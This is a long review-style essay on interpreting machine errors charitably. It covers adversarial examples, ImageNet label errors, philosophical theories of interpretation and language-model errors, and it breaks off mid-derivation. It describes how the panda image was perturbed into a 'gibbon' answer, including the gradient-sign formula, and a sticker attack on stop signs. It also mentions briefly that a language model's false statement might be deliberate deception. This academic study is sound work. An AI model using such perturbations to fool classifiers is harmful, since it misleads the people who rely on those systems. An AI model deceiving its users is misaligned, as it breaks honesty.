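# Charitable interpretation of machine errors as reasonable by the model's own lights

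## What makes a machine's answer an error

Charitable interpretation of machine errors means trying to explain a wrong answer from an AI system as reasonable, given what the system had learned and the information it had. An uncharitable interpretation treats the same answer as a malfunction or an accident. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the best-known example, in which each number that makes up a photograph of a panda was shifted by about one step of brightness, the smallest change an ordinary digital image can record. A person sees no difference between the two versions, but an image-recognition network called GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda and the altered copy a gibbon. The philosopher Buckner (2020) reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the network gave the gibbon label with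 99.3 per cent confidence.

GoogLeNet is a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a score that people read as its confidence. It learned to recognise pandas from examples rather than hand-written rules. Its makers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each with a training label naming one of 1,000 classes. An automatic procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers, or weights, until its answers mostly matched these labels. The network ended up with learned features, which are patterns in the pixels that raise or lower a label's score. Some may be things a person would point to, such as a black ear, while others may be invisible to people. The invisible ones include non-robust features, which help to predict the label in ordinary photographs but reverse under a tiny change to the image.

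Goodfellow's team produced the gibbon answer by computing, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's penalty for the correct label, and then moving it one small step in that direction. The added pattern is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the picture, y its label, θ the weights, J the penalty that training tries to reduce, and ε the size of the step, here 0.007. When given the pattern alone, the network labeled it "nematode", with low confidence.

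The altered panda is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after they altered a random selection of photographs so slightly that they looked unchanged and got another network, AlexNet, to label every one an ostrich. Researchers keep proposing defences that others then break, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence is at once scalable, provably sound and robust in practice against the attacks that matter for deployed systems. The definition has barely changed. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), an adversarial example is a natural-looking input, made by a small and carefully chosen change to a real one, to get the wrong output. Most of that definition is easy to check, but it is harder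 to decide whether an output is wrong.

### Wrong by which standard

Turing (1950) distinguished two kinds of machine mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion, such as typing out a false equation, can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. GoogLeNet made no error of functioning when it processed the altered panda image, because it carried out its arithmetic as usual. It produced a high score at one position in a list of 1,000, and people attach the word "gibbon" to that position. If they attached a different meaning to it, the answer might not count as an error.

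A machine's answer can be judged against the label a human would give, the label in the training data, the purpose the system is deployed for, or the category the model has learned. The same answer can be correct by one of these standards and wrong by another. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a toy pistol "gun". A person would probably call it a toy. The label in the data could well be "gun", if the picture turned up in a web search for guns. The answer suits an airport that wants every gun-shaped object pulled aside for inspection, but not a toy shop counting its stock. And if the network has learned to respond to an outline with a barrel and a grip, it has applied that category correctly.

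The answer "gibbon" is an error because people label the image a panda. Szegedy and colleagues assume that a small perturbation cannot change the category of object an image shows. This is uncontroversial for the panda, but human labels for other images are less settled than the assumption suggests. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team in Prague relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to test networks on ImageNet. The team had to decide whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and added a separate mark for toys, drawings and other imitations. It first asked annotators to label every object in view, but gave this up because the result depended on how hard each person looked.

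The label in the data may itself be wrong or incomplete. In the original ImageNet, it typically came from the search query that had retrieved the photograph. Volkov and colleagues find that about 12 per cent of the original labels are incorrect, including those on the 3.8 per cent of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the photographs have several valid labels, but the original allowed only one. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. The new labels may also contain errors, since the annotators were not wildlife experts and a second round of checking is still under way, but they differ from the originals too much for the gap to be only a difference of opinion.

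A network's answer can therefore be wrong by the human label because it matches the data label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that on test photographs whose labels human reviewers had corrected, larger networks matched the original, mistaken labels more often than smaller networks did, and matched the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had learned the dataset's patterns of mislabelling. The figures from Prague fit this. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, beats the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 by about 14 percentage points across the relabelled photographs. But on those where a single new label contradicts the old one, EVA-02 scores 36 per cent and GPT-5.4 scores 46. Some of EVA-02's errors there probably reproduce what it learned from its training labels.

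It is also common for a correct answer to be marked wrong because the label is mistaken. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, rescored several models against new labels for 625 of the classes. PaliGemma 2's accuracy rose from 37.1 to 47.9 per cent and GPT-4o's from 76.4 to 82.4, while EVA-02's did not rise. Part of the increase comes from more lenient scoring, because the new scheme accepts any of several labels and counts every answer as correct when a photograph has no valid label. But when annotators reviewed difficult photographs on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they adopted its answer or added it to theirs in about half the cases, so a good share of its apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes.

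Even marking an answer against a fixed label involves a choice. When Kisel and colleagues gave models the full list of 1,000 class names, some replied with a name that was not on it. The usual rule counts such a reply as an error. The team instead matched it to the listed name closest in meaning, which raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 43.4 to 52.7 per cent on the original labels without any change in its replies. Whether to accept a near miss in wording depends on what the answer is for. A program that can only read names from the list will fail on it, but a person who asked what was in the picture will not mind.

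In this report, the target standard is the standard people use to judge an output wrong. In most of the debate, that is the human label. An answer is right by the model's own lights if it is right according to the categories, information and aims that an interpreter attributes to the model. The phrase does not imply that the model is conscious of anything.

### Causes, patterns and reasons

People who say that an error "makes sense" can mean different things. They may mean that they know what caused it, that errors of this sort are regular enough to predict, or that there was a reason in favour of the answer.

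An error can be unpredictable even when its cause is known. Suppose a stray particle flips one bit of a computer's memory during a calculation, and the computer labels a picture of a cat "teapot". An engineer may be able to trace the whole chain of events afterwards, but nobody could have predicted the error, and it will not happen again in the same way.

An error can be predictable without the network having a reason for it. Imagine a camera with one dead pixel, which leaves a black dot in the corner of each picture, and a network that happens to answer "teapot" whenever the dot is there. The cause is known and the error is perfectly regular, but nothing counted in favour of "teapot". Now suppose that all the teapots in the training photographs had been taken with that camera, and nothing else had. The dot was then an excellent sign of a teapot in those photographs, and a network that relied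 on it was relying on evidence, although that evidence fails when the camera is used to photograph something else. The pixel and the wrong label are the same in both cases, but only in the second did the training data give the network a reason for its answer.

Ordinary misidentifications often have a reason in this sense. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, an American snake that has evolved to look almost the same. The Prague team identified it correctly only after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Anyone who had answered "horned viper" would have been wrong, but with good grounds. Turing noted more generally that a machine that draws conclusions by induction from past cases must be expected to reach a false one occasionally, even if its method has no fault.

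Researchers have had a candidate cause for the panda error since 2014. In the simplest classifiers, the score of a label is a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture. If n numbers each move by ε in the direction that favours the wrong label, and the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by εmn. With ε = 0.007 and a picture made of 150,000 numbers, the score moves by 1,050 times the average weight, though no single number has changed enough for anyone to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen in them. Their method also makes the errors predictable enough to produce on demand. With a larger ε, it caused a network that reads handwritten digits to misread 89.4 per cent of the altered ones.

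"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that it is "not rational" for a classifier to answer differently because of differences finer than a digital image's precision, since those differences carry no information. The argument is good for changes smaller than the smallest step the image format can record, but the change to the paper's panda image was equal to that step. Experiments have to settle whether differences so slight can help a network identify the animal in a photograph.

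### The charitable claim and its rivals

The charitable claim about an answer that is wrong by the target standard has three parts. First, an interpreter can attribute some category, body of information or aim to the model on grounds other than the answer itself. Second, the answer was correct, or at least well supported, when judged by that category, information or aim. Third, the model gave the answer because of it.

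Without other grounds for attributing a category to the model, the claim would be empty, because an interpreter could always invent one, such as "gibbons and also this panda", that makes the answer right. The claim also requires that the model gave the answer because of the category or the information, which rules out coincidental fits. In the story where the dot means nothing, someone might notice that the cat was curled up in the shape of a teapot, but the network would still have been responding to the dot.

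Early experiments on adversarial examples count against one rival explanation, that the error is noise, an accident of the particular network or its training examples. Szegedy and colleagues worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits. Deliberate changes with an average size of about 0.06 made two of these networks fail on every digit, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on separate examples, at rates ranging from 2 per cent for some pairs of networks to 87 per cent for others. Goodfellow's team found that when a deep network and a much simpler one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The deep network and a third type of network agreed in 54.3 per cent of such cases. Two networks guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits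 would agree only about 11 per cent of the time. Accidents peculiar to one network should not produce this much agreement. Noise is still a good explanation of many other errors, including the flipped bit.

The other rival is harder to refute because it accepts that the errors are systematic. On this view, which Buckner wants researchers to take seriously, the gibbon may be an artefact, a regular pattern that a method of processing creates when applied to the world, as a camera lens creates a flare when it faces the sun. An artefact has a cause and people can learn to predict it, but someone who reports a flare as a bright disc over the trees has not discovered an object in the scene that everyone else missed.

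Two practical questions depend on which explanation is right, and the first is how much to trust the system. Rathkopf and Heinrichs use the term "strange errors" for errors that look absurd to people because they depend on a difference that people cannot see or would think irrelevant. Suppose a hospital learns that its diagnostic system makes such errors, and that each was reasonable by the system's own lights. Should its doctors rely on the system more, because it has been detecting something real, or less, because they cannot see what that is and so cannot tell when it will mislead them?

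The other question is about blame. Buckner describes an experiment in which stickers on a stop sign led a recognition system to classify it as a yield sign. If a car with such a system drove on and hit someone, its manufacturer might correctly explain why "yield" was a sensible answer given everything the system had learned. The injured person could reasonably ask why that should affect who is at fault.

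## How theories of interpretation make sense of mistakes

To call a wrong answer reasonable by the model's own lights, an interpreter has to work out what those lights are, often from little more than the answers themselves. Philosophers have long studied the same problem in people, asking how someone could find out what a stranger believes from only what the stranger says and does. Their theories treat mistakes differently, so each leads to a different interpretation of the panda example.

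The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the example of two friends watching a boat. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. A ketch goes by, and one friend admires it but calls it a yawl. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely saw it correctly and uses "yawl" for what the other calls a ketch. The listener has to work out what his friend believes and what he means by "yawl" together, because neither can be known without the other.

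### Error as what is left over

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson described how an interpreter could work out what a speaker means and believes without knowing either in advance. She first records which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. For example, Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is dry. She then assumes that most of Kurt's beliefs are true and most of his reasoning is sound, which is the principle of charity. This lets her assume that he believes roughly what she can see for herself, and infer that "Es regnet" means that it is raining. Once she knows what many of his sentences mean, she can identify beliefs she could not have guessed. She also infers his desires from his choices, and revises earlier conclusions when that makes her overall interpretation fit better. Some sentences that Kurt accepts will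 still be false on her interpretation, and she counts these as his errors.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes a similar task in machine learning notation. An agent with an objective and an environment must find a policy, a rule for what to do: f(objective, environment) = policy. An observer who sees only the policy must run f backwards, which usually gives more than one solution. For example, someone who loses a chess game in ten moves may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. An interpreter who assumed only that the player reasons well would prefer the second explanation and treat every blunder as a skilled attempt to lose, so she also needs some independent idea of what the player wants.

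Davidson thought that interpreters have to be charitable. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he asked whether people in antiquity really believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, and if someone believes none of this, it is doubtful that they are thinking about the earth. A false belief has to be about something, and it takes many true beliefs to settle what that is. An interpreter can therefore identify a speaker's error only if the two agree about much else. If she finds too little agreement, she loses her grounds for attributing any beliefs to the speaker, including false ones.

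GoogLeNet's labels match people's for most ordinary photographs, so an interpreter has reason to read "gibbon" as meaning gibbon and to count that label on the altered panda photograph as a mistake. If GoogLeNet assigned labels at random, "gibbon" would not be a mistake about anything. But the amount of agreement depends on which pictures the interpreter counts. An interpreter who had seen only the altered photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" might translate the word as "picture".

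Davidson would not have said that the network had a false belief. He argued in the same paper that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that beliefs may be mistaken, and that it can understand this only if it interprets the speech of others. An image classifier does neither, so people who apply his procedure to machines drop this condition and attribute states that explain the answers the way beliefs would.

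Charity can also conceal mistakes. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) builds the principle of charity, which Davidson described as interpreting in a way that "optimizes agreement", into a method for translating arguments into formal logic. The method assumes that each argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and it discards translations on which it does not. This is sensible if the argument's author was competent. If the argument was bad, the method may still find a reading on which it works, and the author may never have meant that reading.

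### Charity, humanity and knowledge

Richard Grandy raised a related problem in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. Out of Paul's sight, in the garden, a philosopher is drinking a real martini. An interpreter who only wants Paul's remark to be true will take it to be about the man in the garden, but then she cannot explain how Paul knew. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which the interpreter chooses the reading that makes the connections between the speaker's beliefs, desires and surroundings as much like her own as possible. On that reading, Paul was talking about the man in front of him and made a natural mistake, since anyone standing where he stood might have taken the water for a martini.

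Timothy Williamson proposed in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that interpreters should maximise knowledge instead of true belief. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates the difference with the example of a man who stands in front of Bea and concludes from the shape of her face that "she" has certain character traits. Those traits belong to Ceres, who is somewhere else. An interpreter who maximises true belief would therefore favour Ceres as the referent of "she", while one who maximises knowledge would favour Bea, because the man can see that Bea is there and nobody can learn a person's character by studying faces.

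The principles of humanity and knowledge support the same readings of the martini and Bea examples, but different readings of the panda example. "Gibbon" could have its ordinary meaning, which makes the answer false, or it could mean a pattern of pixels that raises the gibbon score, which makes the answer true.

Davidson's principle of charity requires more than making a speaker's answers true. If it didn't, the second reading would be the better one, because an interpreter could stretch the pattern to make every answer the network gives true. Davidson's interpreter looks for agreement about a world that she and the speaker both respond to, and a person who cannot see the pattern has no opinion about it for the network to share. She therefore keeps the ordinary reading, which lets her agree with the network on thousands of photographs, and treats its one false answer, about the panda, as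 a mistake.

The principle of humanity has much more trouble. It works well on the sidewinder that ImageNet labels a horned viper, since most people would confuse the two snakes. It even works on the network that labels a black dot "teapot" after training on photographs of teapots that all had one, since a person who learned the word only from those photographs might pick up on the dot too. But it is hard to apply to GoogLeNet's answer to the altered panda, because being in the network's position could mean two things. If it means looking at the picture, a person would say "panda", and the network's answer is one that no human would give. If it means receiving 150,000 numbers, without eyes or any experience of animals, after practice on a huge collection of labelled lists of numbers, nobody can say what a person would answer. People use their own habits of seeing to imagine themselves in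 another's place, and this exercise removes those habits.

An interpreter who relies on the principle of humanity will therefore tend to call the panda answer a malfunction, but she has shown only that she cannot imagine giving it herself. Suppose explorers meet a creature that senses by radar, and it walks into a fence that radar passes through. None of them would have made that error, but they can explain it once they learn how the creature senses. They assume that it reasons as they do but senses differently. This looser version of the principle handles alien perceivers better, but it rules out very little unless the interpreter has evidence about their senses other than their errors.

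Under Williamson's rule, the verdict depends on how the network reached its answer. The network cannot know that the altered picture shows a gibbon, because the picture doesn't show one. An interpreter could credit it with knowing that the picture contains a certain pattern, but only if the pattern leads to the answer by a dependable route. A good candidate would be a pattern that the network learned because it accompanies gibbons in ordinary photographs. If the pattern leads to the answer only through an accident of the weights, the network has no more knowledge than a person who judges character from faces. This rule is the most useful of the three for alien errors, because experiments can provide evidence about the route, and the verdict doesn't depend on whether people can imagine how the error might make sense.

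For machines, *Making AI Intelligible* proposes maximising the interpreter's knowledge instead of the system's. In the panda example, this restores the ordinary reading, on which "gibbon" means gibbon. People know a lot about gibbons and nothing about the pattern, so they learn more from the network's answers on that reading. Under this rule, the case for treating a label as the name of a category is weaker when the category is harder for people to perceive.

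### When the assumption of rationality fails

Daniel Dennett was less concerned with what words mean than with predicting what a system will do. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one uses the machine's physical state and the laws of physics. This is far too laborious for chess, but it is the only way to predict a breakdown, such as what happens when the machine is unplugged. From the design stance, one uses the program and assumes that it runs properly. From the intentional stance, one works out the best move given the computer's goals and information, assuming that the program is good as well as working. Dennett treats the choice as practical. The intentional stance works best for an opponent, the design stance for an engineer improving the machine, and the physical stance for someone repairing it.

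A prediction from the intentional stance can fail because the program has a weakness. Dennett describes how people respond when such predictions fail for another person. They first revise their assumptions about what the person knows: he must not have heard, or perhaps he does not know English. They may also revise their assumptions about his goals, and only later do they doubt that he is rational. In extreme cases they stop explaining his behavior by reasons and learn his patterns of response, which is a kind of design stance. A charitable interpreter of machine errors goes through the same sequence.

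People can also give up too early on finding reasons for a machine's behavior. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol, at one point playing a move that looked irrational to him but turned out to be strong. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, accepts that Lee's only practical way to predict the program was to ask what a rational opponent would do. But he objects to how people later explained the move, by saying that AlphaGo had "discovered" or "understood" something. He argues that using such words so loosely hides how little the explanation contains.

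Dennett admits that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other. But he thinks an explorer could still interpret creatures on a distant planet that are as unlike humans as possible, because natural selection gives her reason to expect that they mostly do what helps them survive in their surroundings, given their bodies and senses. For an artificial network, training would have to provide that reason. Dennett also requires that a system possess its information in a form it can use. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia but cannot read its language does not know what is in it. Likewise, a pattern may be present in the panda picture, and even somewhere in the network, without contributing to the network's answer.

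The intentional stance poorly predicts GoogLeNet's answer to the altered panda picture. An interpreter who treats the network as a competent judge of animals will predict "panda", but an engineer who uses the calculation by which Goodfellow's team altered the picture can predict that the answer will change. By Dennett's practical test, the design stance is better here. To defend the intentional stance, someone would have to attribute beliefs to the network that predict its answers to altered pictures about as well as the calculation does.

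Dennett went further in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), arguing that where rationality fails, no description in terms of beliefs and desires will be quite right, and the interpreter has to move down to the design or physical stance. He was replying to the philosopher Stephen Stich, whose essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981) agrees with much of Dennett's theory but objects to its "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". Dennett's working rules give a system the beliefs it ought to have, considering its senses, needs and history, and the desires it ought to have, and then predict that it will act rationally on them. Stich argues that people explain one another's irrational behaviour in terms of beliefs all the time. For example, if a boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents, we can say that he got his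 sum wrong and still think of him as having beliefs.

Dennett replied by asking whether the boy believes that 25 minus 12 is 11, that the coins in his hand add up to 13, or something else. If someone questions him, he may reject every suggestion and correct himself. Dennett concluded that there may be no fact about which false belief he had, and that the real explanation is a slip in his counting process.

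This is convincing for slips but less so for errors that people repeat and defend. Stich (1985) points to experiments in which people systematically violate standards of good reasoning, and rejects philosophical arguments that no experiment could demonstrate irrationality. If someone keeps making the same bad inference, an interpreter who attributes it to them will predict their behavior better than one who assumes they are rational. Adversarial errors are systematic too, so Dennett's answer about the lemonade does not settle how to describe them. But Stich offers little help with machines. He argued in a 1983 book that people attribute beliefs by comparing others with themselves. If so, attribution becomes less reliable the more alien the system is, as it does under the principle of humanity.

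There may also be errors that none of the stances explains well. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* gives the example of a large flock of birds, whose shifting patterns are hard to predict from the birds' wiring, any function or any goal. It suggests that some odd AI behaviour could be similar, but gives no specific example.

### Explanations of automated decisions

Zerilli applies Dennett's idea to decisions that affect people's lives. If a network rates a prisoner as likely to reoffend and a parole board refuses to release him, the prisoner will want to know whether the decision was justified. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough to answer this, even if it leaves out nearly everything about how the network works. He claims only that something in the network's behaviour plays the part that beliefs play in explaining a person's behaviour,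 not that the network literally believes anything.

Zerilli argues partly by comparing machines with human officials. If a council bans tall buildings, people ask what considerations persuaded the majority rather than asking to scan the councillors' brains. He argues that a machine doing an official's job should normally meet the same standard, especially since brains are as hard to follow in detail as neural networks. He also argues that such explanations are short enough to understand and yield predictions that anyone can check. Suppose the explanation is that a network has learned to rate prisoners as high-risk if their offence scores above 8 for seriousness and they are over 21. The network should then rate a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7 as low-risk, and the explanation is wrong if it doesn't.

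One of his examples is a network that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. In its training photographs, wolves generally had snow behind them and huskies did not. It is easy to describe the network as believing that snow means a wolf and concluding that a picture with snow shows a wolf. The conclusion follows from the belief, and the training photographs supported the belief, but snow is not a property of wolves. This explanation makes the error intelligible and also shows that the answer was unjustified.

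Zerilli says that deeper explanations are needed when an intentional explanation does not predict well, when engineers have to find a malfunction, and perhaps when a system is too simple for its output to count as a decision. He also discusses cases in which people know a system's reason but cannot evaluate it. A medical system may find that asthma goes with recovery from pneumonia, which looks absurd unless one knows that doctors treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively. Sometimes nobody can supply such a fact, and the explanation ends with the correlation. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss the system's finding just because it is counterintuitive. If GoogLeNet had learned that an invisible pattern indicates gibbons, people would likewise know its reason but be unable to judge whether it was a good one.

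Zerilli's standard is too weak for the charitable claim in one respect, because it allows an explanation to be highly idealised as long as it predicts the system's behaviour. He considers a model that rates prisoners by age and criminal history, both correlated with race. An explanation based on race might predict the scores well, and Zerilli would call it somewhat misleading but still valuable. But a charitable explanation has to identify why the model gave its answer, and this model did not use race.

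### Beliefs read from the inside

One way to find out which factor a model used is to look at its internal states. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes using them to work out an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as what it believes, wants and expects. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to work with. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man and asked her to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Nobody has that much information about a person, but engineers can record almost everything that happens inside a network.

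Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record that its goal is to win and that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square. A fuller version would record the reasons for each attitude. Someone could use such a log to trace an error to the belief it came from. Chalmers expects developing thought logs to take decades, and current methods cover only small parts of the task.

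The methods rest on two ideas, that an internal state represents whatever it reliably occurs with and that its content depends on what it leads the system to do. Researchers tested both on a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a small program that reads another network's internal activity, to tell whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activity to indicate white where the piece was black, the network chose moves better suited to a white piece. Those moves could be poor on the actual board but sensible on the board the network represented. This is good evidence for a charitable explanation, because the researchers had identified the false "belief" before they saw the moves.

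Results with language models are less consistent. Another team altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the opening words of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that such internal methods should start from behaviour. A probe that seems to detect what a model takes to be true may be detecting what experts widely believe, because the two coincide in most test sentences. It also may not distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as an engineer might assume that a bridge is weaker than she believes it to be. Beliefs change with the evidence,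 while acceptance also changes with the stakes, so researchers have to vary both the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does to tell them apart. Friedman and Duede and Chalmers all allow both internal and behavioural evidence, and they disagree mostly about which should guide the other. For errors, Friedman and Duede have the better case, since one internal snapshot cannot show whether the model would still give a wrong answer in different circumstances.

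### Wrong answers from language models

Much recent work on language models follows Davidson and Dennett. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines their position, interpretationism, roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the idea to a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character's many conversations that day have little in common unless one assumes that it wants the party to happen.

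Wrong answers are harder to account for. Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief if it keeps giving the same wrong answer, and no settled belief if its answer changes with the wording of the question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider a more general worry, that language models may represent the world but behave in too disorganised a way to count as having beliefs. On this view, the unstable errors would not be mistaken beliefs, for the reason Davidson gave about too little agreement.

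A language model's answer may also not express its own belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what language models seem to believe changes easily with context, and that they often take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A model that says the sun goes round the earth may be mistaken, deceiving someone, or speaking as a medieval astronomer. An interpreter of language models has to rule out hidden motives, which Zerilli could assume were absent from the classifiers he discussed.

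The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang doubt that language models have any thoughts to interpret. As *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) reports their argument, a thinker must draw correct inferences in most cases, and an inference is correct if the premises entail or support the conclusion. They hold that any premises a language model had would be about patterns in words and would not support conclusions about the world. The model would therefore be irrational almost all the time, so they conclude that it does not think. A charitable interpreter could answer that the model's conclusions are also about words. That would make its inferences correct, but the model would then have no opinions about the world and could not be mistaken about it.

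Evidence that models answer rationally does not directly refute this argument. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave a range of models established questionnaires on rationality and found high scores overall, particularly for larger models. But well-known questionnaires may appear in the training data, and good answers do not show what the premises were about. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes measuring when attributing beliefs to an AI agent will help predict what it does. It requires that the agent handle context well and make good use of its earlier interactions before beliefs are attributed to it, and that it revise its plans as it works before desires are. An interpreter would stop relying on the intentional stance when the scores were low. If the scores track how well the predictions turn out, people could apply Dennett's advice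 before an error occurs.

*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects the whole approach. It argues that people instinctively see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation, and that this instinct is wrong and dangerous with language models. This is a good reason to distrust a first impression that a fluent answer reflects a belief. It is less of an objection to an interpreter who makes predictions from the beliefs she attributes and stops attributing those beliefs when the predictions fail.

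Friedman and Duede describe a charitable reading of the best-known kind of language-model error, confidently stating something false. Duede and other colleagues have argued that these "hallucinations" resemble human storytelling, where people fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible detail to keep a story consistent. An invented detail can be a success by the standard of a good story. But this reading depends on assuming that the model aims to tell a good story, and a user who asks for the date of a court ruling wants the correct date.

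## Explaining an error by the task the model was trained on

An interpreter who claims that a model aims to tell a good story needs evidence for that aim besides the stories. The obvious place to look is the training task, which engineers chose and have usually described publicly, at least in outline. If an answer that fails the user would have done well on that task, the interpreter can explain the error using facts she could have known before it happened.

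This kind of explanation is a rational reconstruction, which shows that an output was a good answer to the problem the system was actually solving, given its information and limits. Psychologists developed a method for explaining human behaviour this way, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

### Deriving the best behaviour

The psychologist Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), called his method rational analysis. The analyst states what the system is trying to achieve, describes its environment, and assumes as little as possible about its computational limits. From these she derives the best possible behaviour and compares it with what people actually do. If the two differ, she revises her assumptions and tries again. Anderson stresses in *Is human cognition adaptive?* that the predictions come from the statistics of the environment rather than from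 a theory of how the mind is built.

Anderson applied the method to memory. Someone who has not needed a fact for years is unlikely to need it tomorrow. If searching memory takes effort, it makes sense for old, unused facts to become harder to retrieve, so a well-adapted memory would forget some things.

An analyst who can revise the assumed goal, environment and limits after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal. A reconstruction is much more convincing when the analyst fixes these assumptions first and the behaviour then matches the prediction.

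The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a more sweeping defence of human reasoning in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), arguing that no experiment could show ordinary people's underlying ability to reason to be faulty. Psychologists had by then collected many problems that most people seemed to get wrong. In one, a taxi hits someone at night in a city where 85 per cent of taxis are green and 15 per cent blue. A witness who names the right colour 80 per cent of the time says the taxi was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at about 80 per cent. The textbook answer is 41 per cent, because the witness would wrongly call a green taxi blue in 17 per cent of such accidents (0.85 × 0.2) and rightly call a blue one blue in only 12 per cent (0.15 × 0.8).

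Cohen thought the people in the experiment could be right. The textbook calculation suits someone who wants to be correct as often as possible over a long series of accidents, but a juror wants to know about this accident, and in Cohen's view the sizes of the two fleets gave her no information about it.

In his general argument, Cohen compared reasoning with grammar. Linguists work out the grammar of English from native speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable, so they can catch a speaker in a slip but cannot discover that native speakers as a whole have the grammar wrong. Cohen held that philosophers find the rules of good reasoning in the same way, from ordinary people's considered judgements about particular inferences. Because those judgements also reveal what people's ability to reason consists of, the ability and the rules have to match. On this view, an experiment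 can reveal slips, illusions or a lack of education, or that the experimenter has applied the wrong rule.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 29 commentaries, including one by Stich. The main reply, which Stich had worked out with the psychologist Richard Nisbett, is that people's considered judgements can be bad. Some gamblers believe, even after thinking it over, that black is due after a run of reds. If careful reflection were enough to make a rule correct, this rule would be correct for them, although earlier spins don't affect the next one.

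The reply seems right, and Cohen's general argument would be little help with machines anyway, since nobody derives the rules of arithmetic or spelling from a language model's considered judgements. His treatment of the taxi problem applies better to them, because it depends only on whether people had grounds for answering a different question from the one the experimenter meant.

Chater and Oaksford, in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, use Anderson's method to reinterpret experiments that seem to show irrationality. In their best-known case, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The logically correct choice is A and 7, but many people choose A and 2. Chater and Oaksford treat the choice as a search for information. If most things are neither A nor 2, as they assume,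 turning over the 2 is more informative on average than turning over the 7. Their account also predicts that people will choose the 7 more often when 2s are common, so an experiment could count against it, whereas none could count against Cohen's general argument.

### Errors that favour likely text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied Anderson's method to language models. They took the goal to be predicting the next word, the environment to be internet text, and the limits to be those of a neural network. They left out the later training that tunes a model to follow instructions. From these assumptions they predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

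A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "How" into "Ipx". Anyone who can count backwards through the alphabet can decode any message written this way.

Likelihood comes in because a language model looks for the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

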